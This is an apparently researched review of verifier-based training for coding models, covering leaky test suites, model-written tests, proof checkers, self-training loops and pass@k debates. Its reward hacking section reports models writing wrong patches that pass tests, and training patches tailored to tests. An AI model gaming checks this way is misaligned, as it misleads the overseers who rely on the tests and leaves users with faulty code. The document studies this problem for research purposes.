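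Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on original SWE-Gym tasks and, separately, on an audited set of the same size and difficulty. The audit had mainly removed tasks whose tests wrongly rejected correct patches. Training on the audited set led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference.

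*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026), a preregistered experiment, also found little harm from wrongly accepted programs. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, once with about three tests per problem and once with about a hundred different ones. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, yet the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on unseen problems. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training didn't make them more frequent.

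Accepting incorrect programs seems to do the most harm when a model learns by copying accepted programs, because each incorrect one becomes a bad example. The reinforcement learning results offer limited reassurance, because Chuyifei Zhang's models were small and trained for only 400 steps. A stronger model might find gaps in the tests that these models did not.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A program that merely stored the answers for 2024, 2023 and 2000 would be a hack, but the tests would not distinguish it from the leap-year function, which is an honest mistake. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, also counts attempts to obtain hidden answers or tamper with the measurement as reward hacking. It distinguishes all attempts from those that could plausibly have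 changed the reward, so a rate of reward hacking is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it counts.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to find wrong patches that pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that people had screened for faulty tests. A patch counted as wrong if it behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer, stronger Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8%, so the same tests were much less secure against the stronger model. Some of the differences may be harmless, and Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on an input mentioned in the task for only 21.8% of tasks.

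Those models had instructions to look for gaps. In ordinary training data, the rates are lower:

| Public training set | Accepted patches checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

Some of the wrong fixes were tailored to the tests, and others were simply mistakes. Models made these judgements after running the code, without human labels. A second model review of the SWE-smith patches was stricter, and counting every patch judged wrong in either review raises the share of wrong patches to 10.5%.

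Learned judges can also be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues found that changing only a game's artwork, even to randomly chosen pictures, multiplied the art score from one benchmark's visual judge by 1.8. A model trained against that judge could improve its score without writing better games.

### Tests that a model writes for itself

A system without human-written tests can have the model write them, but a model rewarded when programs pass its tests can easily earn that reward by writing tests that every program passes. CoVer, a method from *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026), instead rewards a test for separating good programs from bad ones.

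One model writes 16 programs and 32 tests for each problem. The system ranks the tests to put invalid and duplicate ones last, keeps the first 16, and runs every program on each. It then calculates how much information each test's results give about the quality of the programs. Suppose two of four programs are good and two are bad. A test that only the good programs pass gets the full reward, one bit of information. A test that all four pass gets nothing, and so does a test that one good program and one bad program pass. A test that only the bad programs pass is also informative, but the system gives it no reward because it favors the bad programs.

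CoVer raised the average score on five benchmarks from 30.2% to 35.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 35.8% to 42.9% for a 14-billion-parameter one. An earlier method that trains one model to write both programs and tests had already reached 34.5% and 42.1%, so CoVer improved on it by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. CoVer measures a program's quality by the share of supplied, trusted tests that it passes. The trained model can write tests for new problems, but during training it needed the supplied tests to determine which of its own were good.

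Without such a reference, model-written tests are often wrong. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the correct fix. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a wrong patch passed during training because a model-written test checked only one of the two places that needed checking. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests reduced the acceptance of wrong solutions from 20.28% to 3.00%, but they also reduced the acceptance of correct solutions from 100% to 80.52%, which could be detected only by using known correct solutions.

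### Predicting what a program would do

Running code can be slow or awkward, especially when a program depends on a lot of other software. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the result instead. They recorded the line-by-line behaviour of about 30 million Python functions, had a language model turn the records into plain-English explanations, and trained on those. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions.

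The stronger of Maimon and colleagues' models, based on an open model called CWM, correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80.2% of the time on one set of contest problems and 86.5% on another. When it could compare its predictions with the expected outputs and repair its program, it solved 63.2% of the first set. A version without this feedback solved 60.8%, and one that ran the code solved 65.3%, so prediction gave about half the improvement that execution did. The method works poorly on heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and they tested it only on single-file programs.

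The outside references here are the recorded runs used in training and the expected outputs that come with each problem. A perfect predictor would reduce the computation needed for testing, but the faulty leap-year function would still pass its original three tests.

### Proofs that cover every input

A proof checker can provide the strongest guarantee about a program. The model receives a formal specification and writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A tool breaks this claim into smaller statements, called proof obligations, and tries to verify each one. If they all hold, the program meets the specification for every input the specification covers.

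*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a tool as the reward. The training gave partial credit for each obligation proved, so the model could learn even when every attempt failed, and rejected any attempt that changed the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove. On DafnyBench, a collection of programs with specifications, training raised the share of unseen tasks on which a 35-billion-parameter model wrote a fully verified program from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a yes-or-no reward and otherwise identical settings reached 71.0%.

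The specification still has to come from outside. If its writer believes that every fourth year is a leap year, the checker will certify a function that makes the same mistake. Long specifications leave more room for such mistakes, and in SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real software issues, half the specifications are at least 117 lines long.

In SWE-Proof, the proof covers a small model of the required behaviour, not the project's own code. When Ma and colleagues also asked for a patch to that code, they judged it with the project's hidden tests. Before training, 76.1% of attempts included a complete proof but only 59.6% of patches passed, so at least 16% of attempts had a complete proof but a failed patch. Training raised the share of patches that passed to 72.5%.

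### Who writes the verifiers

People supply most of these references, and companies now pay them to do so. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and a way of scoring them. In February 2026, Scale AI, which sells training data, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026).

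ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American data companies sell roughly $500 million worth of data, including environments, to Chinese AI developers. One of the companies, AfterQuery, reportedly earns half of its $100 million annual revenue from those developers. American developers may pay four or five times the usual price for exclusive access. Some of this rests on anonymous sources, and none of the figures gives the value of environments alone, but they show that developers still find human-made checks worth buying.

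For coding, vendors buy companies' old code, including its bugs and the engineers' fixes. For slide presentations, they may build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants or designers to write a grading guide. Some of the human work has moved from writing answers to writing tasks and judging results, just as people wrote the scoring functions for AlphaEvolve.

Maintaining checks takes work too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 480 of a benchmark's 731 tasks were repaired or removed as a result of work by engineers and automated audits. Rajan puts the effort at 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480 tasks. Rajan still found gaps in 23 of 100 tasks sampled afterwards.

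Many subjects have no easy automatic check. The quality of an essay, a slide deck or a piece of legal advice depends on judgement, and a claim about a new drug or material needs an experiment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, tried to build verifiers for open-ended work. They damaged a response in one known way, such as deleting something the user asked for, and tested whether a verifier ranked the original higher. The best verifier then guided one revision of each new response. In the final evaluation, the revised responses won 59.0% of comparisons with unaided ones for an 8-billion-parameter model and 57.2% for a larger one, where 50% would mean no improvement. The gains are modest, and a verifier that spots deliberate damage may miss the mistakes a model makes naturally.

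### Is a check easier to write than an answer?

Supporters of self-training can reply that checking is often much easier than solving. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be beyond any existing computer, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. FunSearch's cap set was also easy to check. Even a check that takes a lot of effort to create may be worthwhile if it can judge millions of attempts.

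The reply works when the answer contains everything the check needs. A general-purpose program usually doesn't, because someone must also know what it should do on inputs that nobody has listed. A complete check of the leap-year function has to include the century rule:

```python
year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

That line is already a correct program, so writing the check is no easier than writing the answer.

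Using another model as a judge doesn't remove the difficulty. Rajan ran the tests that a model judge said would block wrong patches, and the judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that execution could settle. Chuyifei Zhang cites a 2024 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of trusted labels the evaluation needs. Reusing checks doesn't help much with ordinary software either, because a system that trains on a million different bugs needs a million test suites, even though each suite can check any number of attempts to fix its bug.

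## Training a model on programs it wrote itself

The third premise is that training a model on programs that pass a verifier enables it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The training may instead only help it solve the same problems in fewer attempts.

The basic loop has five steps:

1. Sample. The model writes many programs for each task.
2. Verify. The system runs them and checks the results.
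3. Keep the programs that pass.
4. Train the model to produce those programs when it sees their tasks.
5. Repeat with the trained model.

Repeating the cycle of writing programs and training on the correct ones could matter a great deal. If a model has a 0.1% chance of writing a correct program for some task, a hundred attempts have only about a 10% chance of including one. If training on easier tasks raises the success rate to 1%, the next hundred attempts will probably include a correct program, which can be added to the training set.

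Step 4 can use either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes the kept programs more likely, just as base training made human text more likely. Reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely.

### An early test on programming puzzles

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, ran this loop on puzzles that contain their own verifier. Each puzzle is a Python function `f` that returns True for a correct answer, and a solution is a function `g` that produces one:

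```python
def f(n: int):
    return n > 100 and n % 7 == 3

def g():
    return 101

assert f(g())
```

Three small open models from the GPT-Neo family were each given samples from 155 existing puzzles, without solutions, and wrote new puzzles in the same style. Each model then made 128 attempts at each new puzzle, and a Python interpreter checked the attempts. The first round produced 25,000 pairs of puzzles and correct solutions per model, and the second produced a million.

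The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, then attempted 228 test puzzles. The table below includes Codex, a much stronger coding model from OpenAI.

| Training material for the 2.7-billion-parameter model | Pass@100 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 Codex solutions to the existing puzzles | 10.5% |
| A million pairs from the 125-million-parameter model | 15.4% |
| A million pairs of its own | 20.6% |
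| A million pairs from Codex, unchecked | 21.5% |
| A million pairs from Codex, checked | 38.2% |

Training on its own programs nearly tripled the model's score. Training on programs from a model about one twentieth its size still doubled the score, which shows how much the interpreter's filtering contributed. Most of the improvement came from the first round. The second round used forty times as much data and added so little that the team stopped there. Checked programs from Codex helped far more than the model's own, so the quality of the programs a weak model can write probably limited the loop.

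### Turning a failed program into a correct example

If every program fails a task, step 3 keeps nothing. Hindsight relabelling avoids this by treating a failed program as a correct answer to the task it did solve.

In the falling-cells puzzle from the section on search, `flip` failed because it turned the grid upside down instead of letting the coloured cells drop. To relabel it, the system runs `flip` on the same inputs and records its outputs as the correct ones:

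```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

input     2 0 0         0 4 0         5 0 0
          0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 6
          0 0 3         0 0 0         7 0 0

output    0 0 3         0 0 0         7 0 0
          0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 6
          2 0 0         0 4 0         5 0 0
```

The outputs of `flip` define a new puzzle about turning grids upside down, which `flip` solves perfectly. A program is always a correct answer to a task made from its own outputs, but the task may be worthless. For example, a model would learn almost nothing from a program that returns a blank grid for every input, even though that program also becomes a correct example.

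### SOAR

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) introduces SOAR, a system that combines relabelling with evolutionary search. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a model writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair promising ones. SOAR chooses the answer by a weighted vote, giving more weight to programs that get more of the examples right. It then trains the model on successful repairs and on up to 50 relabelled programs per puzzle, half from among the most accurate and half from among the least accurate.

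The team ran four rounds on 400 training puzzles with known answers. They then trained fresh copies of the models on programs pooled from all five models and all rounds, and ran two more rounds on the 400 test puzzles without access to the answers. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, with 6,000 attempts per puzzle.

| Model (parameters) | Search without training | Trained on its own programs | Trained on pooled programs | After two rounds on the test puzzles |
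|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion) | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

Combining the answers of all five models raised the score to 52%. All five improved substantially, but the pooled programs raised four models' scores much more than their own programs had. The pooled programs also came from more rounds, so other models' work doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, SOAR's headline scores overstate what a single model achieved by learning from its own programs.

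Relabelling helped modestly. In a test with the 14-billion-parameter model, training only on correct programs raised the share of training puzzles solved from 29.3% to 34.7%. Training on the relabelled mix of good and bad programs raised it to 36.5%, but training on relabelled programs chosen at random raised it to only 32.4%.

Without training, the smallest model's score levelled off after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Training raised that limit, but later rounds added less than earlier ones. The programs for solved puzzles also became more and more alike. For unsolved puzzles, variety dropped after the first round and then held steady, but Pourcel and colleagues suspect it was still too low for progress to continue.

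### Formal Disco

Training a model on programs it wrote itself is most valuable where human-written examples are rare. In *Formal Disco*, Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) generated over 100,000 verified programs in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their specifications and proofs, and in two similar systems, Verus and Frama-C. The largest earlier public collection of Dafny programs had fewer than 800 files.

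Formal Disco divides the writing among three kinds of language-model worker. An initiator writes a small program, a fixer repairs programs that fail verification, and an extender adds to those that pass. In a test with Claude Opus 4.5, programs built this way averaged 268 lines, compared with 85 when a single agent wrote and repaired the whole program.

A verifier alone would encourage the workers to write trivial programs, because those are the easiest to prove correct. Poesia and colleagues therefore also measure variety, using entropy. For a feature such as the number of loops, let P(v) be the share of programs in which it has the value v. The entropy is

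H = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

The entropy of the number of loops per program is 0 bits if every program has one loop, and 2 bits if equal numbers of programs have zero, one, two and three loops. Each round of training uses only the one-third of successful programs with the rarest features.

Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, learned first from programs written by Claude models and then from its own. After five rounds, it matched or beat the Claude models at all three tasks in Dafny and Verus. Its programs also varied more than Claude's on nearly all the features the training targeted.

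The team then trained Qwen on exercises made from the generated programs and tested it on programs from existing benchmarks.

| Task | Attempts | Qwen before | Qwen after | Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add proof hints, Dafny | 16 | 19.5% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Add proof hints, Verus | 1 | 8.7% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Prove a lemma, Dafny | 1 | 4.5% | 25.5% | 61.6% |
| Prove a lemma, Dafny | 32 | 20.7% | 39.8% | 61.6% |

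The trained model proved more lemmas in one attempt than the original did in 32. But the process started with Claude's programs, so some of the gain may be skill passed on from a stronger model.

In the Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco*, a blog post from November 2026, the initiators took their ideas from project descriptions on GitHub and examples from the languages' manuals, although the title describes the datasets as grown "from scratch". Without the project descriptions, the programs drifted towards textbook topics such as stacks and search trees. The entropy of the words in their variable and function names fell from 8.1 to 5.9 bits, equivalent to going from about 270 equally common words to 60.

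### The case for sharpening

These gains might be sharpening, which means making a model more likely to give answers it could already give, without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, over many attempts at mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

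An example with two problems shows how this can happen. The first two columns give the chance of success per attempt, and the others give the average pass@k over both problems.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 54% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is about four times as likely to succeed on the first attempt. Given 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only A. Training has made the model more reliable on A but unable to solve the other problem. If training had enabled the model to solve problems the base model couldn't, without losing any others, the trained model would have stayed ahead for any k.

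Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model solved on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. On two of the problems, they found that the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's solutions as its own more typical ones.

A model can also guess the right number if it has enough attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in a set of school word problems, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same overtaking occurred on the code benchmarks, where a model is much less likely to pass every test by luck.

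By contrast, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on reasoning that R1 wrote, outperformed its base model at every k tested. Training can therefore add new methods, at least when the examples come from a stronger model.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the example has a third problem, C, which the base model never solves and the trained model solves 30% of the time. With 256 attempts, each model solves two of the three problems, so their average scores are almost identical. The average doesn't show that, after training, the model can solve C but no longer solves B.

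Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could previously solve.

They attribute this to reinforcement learning training mostly on problems the model can already solve. Training typically makes eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies an almost 100% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256). More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps making the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%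 to 70.6%.

Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This increase is better evidence of new ability than the individual problems that became solvable. If the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so it might have solved some of the newly solved problems with more attempts.

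### Longer training, harder tasks and combined skills

Another reply to Yue's team is that the models needed longer training. Liu and colleagues argued this in 2025 using ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning. But Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems and found that its base model still overtook it once both had somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts per problem.

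Learning to solve tasks on which the base model always fails is stronger evidence of new ability. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses families of artificial coding problems that base models failed even after many attempts. During reinforcement learning, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then the success rate rose abruptly to almost 100%. Sharpening is a poor explanation for this, although artificial problem families may be easier to master than the varied problems of ordinary programming.

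Tools may also make a difference. In one group of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent did slightly worse than the base agent on the first attempt (33% versus 36%). With 64 attempts it did better, because it could solve a few tasks that the base agent couldn't. Sharpening should produce the opposite pattern.

New ability might also come from combining old skills. A model may know how to sort a list and how to remove duplicates, but fail when a task requires both. Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had the individual skills needed to see examples of two-part problems before reinforcement learning improved its results on problems with three to five parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills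 separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

Training directly on combined problems works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on three-part problems to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models handled more numbers than they had seen in training and found solutions with new structures. Reinforcement learning can thus extend skills to longer or new combinations, but it seems to need training tasks that require the model to combine skills.

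### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement could have come from abilities the model already had. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse.

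There are several explanations for the Qwen result. One is that clipping, which limits how much each training step can change the model, can favour answers that are already common, and Qwen often reasons in a style resembling code, which works well on mathematics problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly affects how varied the answers are.

Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model more likely to recall memorized answers.

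*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems. The Qwen model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct, not when they were random. With correct rewards, it surpassed the score it had originally reached when allowed 16 attempts. This doesn't rule out sharpening, because the original model might have scored higher with more attempts.

Whichever explanation is right, the gains from random rewards seem to come from pretraining. A higher score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from its own successes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests training a model with random rewards to find out how much ability it already has. Running this test alongside ordinary reinforcement learning would help distinguish what the model has newly learned from what it could already do.

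### The evidence from 2026

Yang's study contains the best evidence for sharpening and a serious criticism of earlier evidence. He re-examined nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue's team had used. The data showed only one of them ahead at small k and behind at large k, by a narrow margin, and that result disappeared once he corrected for the number of tests.

Length limits were part of the problem, because base models tend to write longer solutions and an answer that gets cut off counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model had 30.6% of its answers cut off, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. On the 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, Yang found clear overtaking for two 1.5-billion-parameter models but none for two 7-billion-parameter ones.

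He then trained a small Qwen model himself and tested it on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four versions trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. The decline therefore seems to come from GRPO rather than training in general.

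Yang also found that training could affect equally difficult problems very differently. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Most of the problems that a base model had solved only once became several times easier. But 2% to 3% of the problems a base model could solve became unsolvable, because the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution, the model usually failed to finish it.

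Two papers from November 2026 examined what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training altered the probabilities of a model's answers but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that internal representations stayed largely unchanged, and that performance improved most on easy problems. Training on hard problems sometimes made new ones solvable, though the model forgot easier ones. This fits the gains and losses that Chen's team observed.

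This evidence applies less directly to the three program-writing loops described earlier, because they all used supervised fine-tuning. They also improved with many attempts (100 for Haluptzok's models, 6,000 for SOAR and 32 for Formal Disco). SOAR and Formal Disco benefited from other models' programs, so Haluptzok's 2.7-billion-parameter model is the clearest case of a model learning from its own work. It still needed existing puzzles to imitate, and it started from a very low score. The experiments suggest that training on self-written programs can help a model solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts, but that the gains from a model's own programs are modest and shrink after a few rounds.

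### What pass@k can decide

Pass@k shows which model solves more problems in a given number of attempts, provided that the verifier is reliable and length limits don't favour one model. Per-problem pass@k can also show that training has made a problem much harder for the model, as with the AIME problem that went from 14 successes to none.

Repeated sampling can't prove that the base model lacked an ability, because failures don't establish that its success rate is zero. The true rate for a problem is probably below about 1.2% after 256 failed attempts and 0.07% after 4,096. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

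By that standard, no training could add a new ability, so the comparison only makes sense for a practical number of attempts. Suppose training raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in ten. The base model could in theory have written the same program, but a loop that makes 6,000 attempts per task would almost never have found it and so could not have trained on it.

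## Whether computation can create information that was not in the data

Experiments with pass@k show how much training on self-written programs has added so far. An argument from information theory seems to prove, without any experiments, that such training can't add information. The argument is that if a model writes programs, runs them and trains on the results, everything it ends up with came from the data and code it started with.

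### The objection

The argument rests on two theorems. One is the data processing inequality, which concerns information about a source. Call the source W, the data collected from it X, and anything computed from those data Y. The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. The inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

In the date-cleaning task, X could be the spreadsheet entry "04/05/2024" and W the date the person meant. If 4 May and 5 April are equally likely, W has one bit of uncertainty. The entry doesn't reduce it, so I(X; W) is zero, and no program that works from the entry alone can raise that value. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) applies the inequality to a learner. Training can't give the learner more new information about its environment than the training data contain.

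The other theorem concerns the information in an object such as a file. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a file x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. If a program f turns x into a new file f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on x. The bound holds because a program can produce f(x) by first producing x and then running f on it. If a 100-byte (800-bit) program prints a gigabyte, the output fills eight billion bits of storage, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 800 bits plus a constant.

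In self-training, x is the original training data and f is the code that samples programs, runs them and updates the weights. Computers usually take the random numbers for sampling from a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a long sequence from a short starting number called a seed. If the seed is written into f, the whole procedure is deterministic. Running it for a million rounds instead of one adds to the description only the number of rounds, which takes about 20 bits. By this measure, a model that has trained on its own programs for a year contains hardly any more information than its original data and code.

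### The AlphaZero puzzle

AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games, is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* where the information in its network came from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, yet training produced a network with tens of millions of parameters that plays better than people. The Kolmogorov bound implies that this network contains little more information than the rules and the algorithm.

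A short program could play chess perfectly if it had enough computing power. Minimax follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and assumes that each player always picks the best move. With about 30 legal moves per turn and 80 turns, there are 30^80 lines, or about 10^118, so nobody can run it. Because the best move in every position follows from the rules, a player with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from AlphaZero's network, but real players would gain a great deal because their computing power is limited.

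### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues accept both theorems but point out that both assume an observer with unlimited computing power when measuring information. They define two quantities for an observer with limited computing time.

Let X be a random dataset and T the number of computing steps allowed. Consider every program P that can, within T steps, generate sample datasets and also calculate the probability P(X) that it assigns to any given dataset. Encoding X with the help of those probabilities takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

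|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that could occur. The two parts of this sum, for the best program, are the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer has to store in order to predict the data. Time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable. Both differ from ordinary Shannon entropy, which ignores the time needed to find and use the pattern. For sequences of a million bits, the three compare as follows:

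| Sequence | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 bit | A few bits | Very small |
| Coin tosses | 1 million bits | About 1 million bits | Very small |
| Output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 bits | About 1 million bits | Very small |

In the last row, computation has created information, although of a useless kind. The generator turns 256 bits into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that this happens if secure generators exist, an assumption that modern cryptography relies on.

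The proof about structure is much weaker. It shows only that the epiplexity of some n-bit datasets grows at least in proportion to log n. If n rises from a million to a billion, log₂ n rises only from about 20 to 30. The case that computation can create a large amount of learnable structure therefore rests on experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search all possible programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each network has absorbed. They use the loss, which here is the number of bits a model needs to encode the next piece of data. The loss falls as the model's predictions improve. If Z_i is the i-th training example, P_i the model just before it trains on that example, and P_M the final model after M examples, then

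epiplexity ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

with the sum running from i = 0 to M − 1. On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. The invented example below gives the average loss per token for four blocks of 1,000 tokens.

| Data | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Final loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple repetition | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 bits |
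| Coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Rich structure | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1,300 bits |

The model learns the repetition almost at once and never learns the coin tosses, so both estimates are low. The estimate is high only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

The area method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't produce a bound, and it doesn't guarantee that the implied program would run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, which usually takes two to ten times as long. They train a student model on samples from a teacher model and add up the differences between the two models' predictions. The area method typically gives estimates several times higher, but their datasets ranked similarly under both. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes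 little enough compute to guide training batch by batch.

For large datasets, Finzi and colleagues derive a formula from published scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With a very large computing budget, the epiplexity of D tokens approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

For text, the fitted constants are β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens. With these constants, the formula gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) for a trillion tokens, after conversion from natural-logarithm units. That is about 3% of the total information in the text, and the rest is unpredictable detail. For a trillion tokens of small images, the same formula gives about 5 billion bits.

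### Three short programs with very different results

Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation creates structure by using elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The three rules in the experiment are short enough to write in Python:

```python
def rule_15(left, centre, right):
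    return 1 - left

def rule_30(left, centre, right):
    return left ^ (centre | right)

def rule_54(left, centre, right):
    return centre ^ (left | right)
```

The symbol `|` gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and `^` gives 1 if exactly one is. Rules 30 and 54 differ only in that `left` and `centre` are swapped.

For each rule, the researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. They estimated the information in 100 million tokens of output. An observer with unlimited computing power would find none, because the first row and the rule fully determine the last row.

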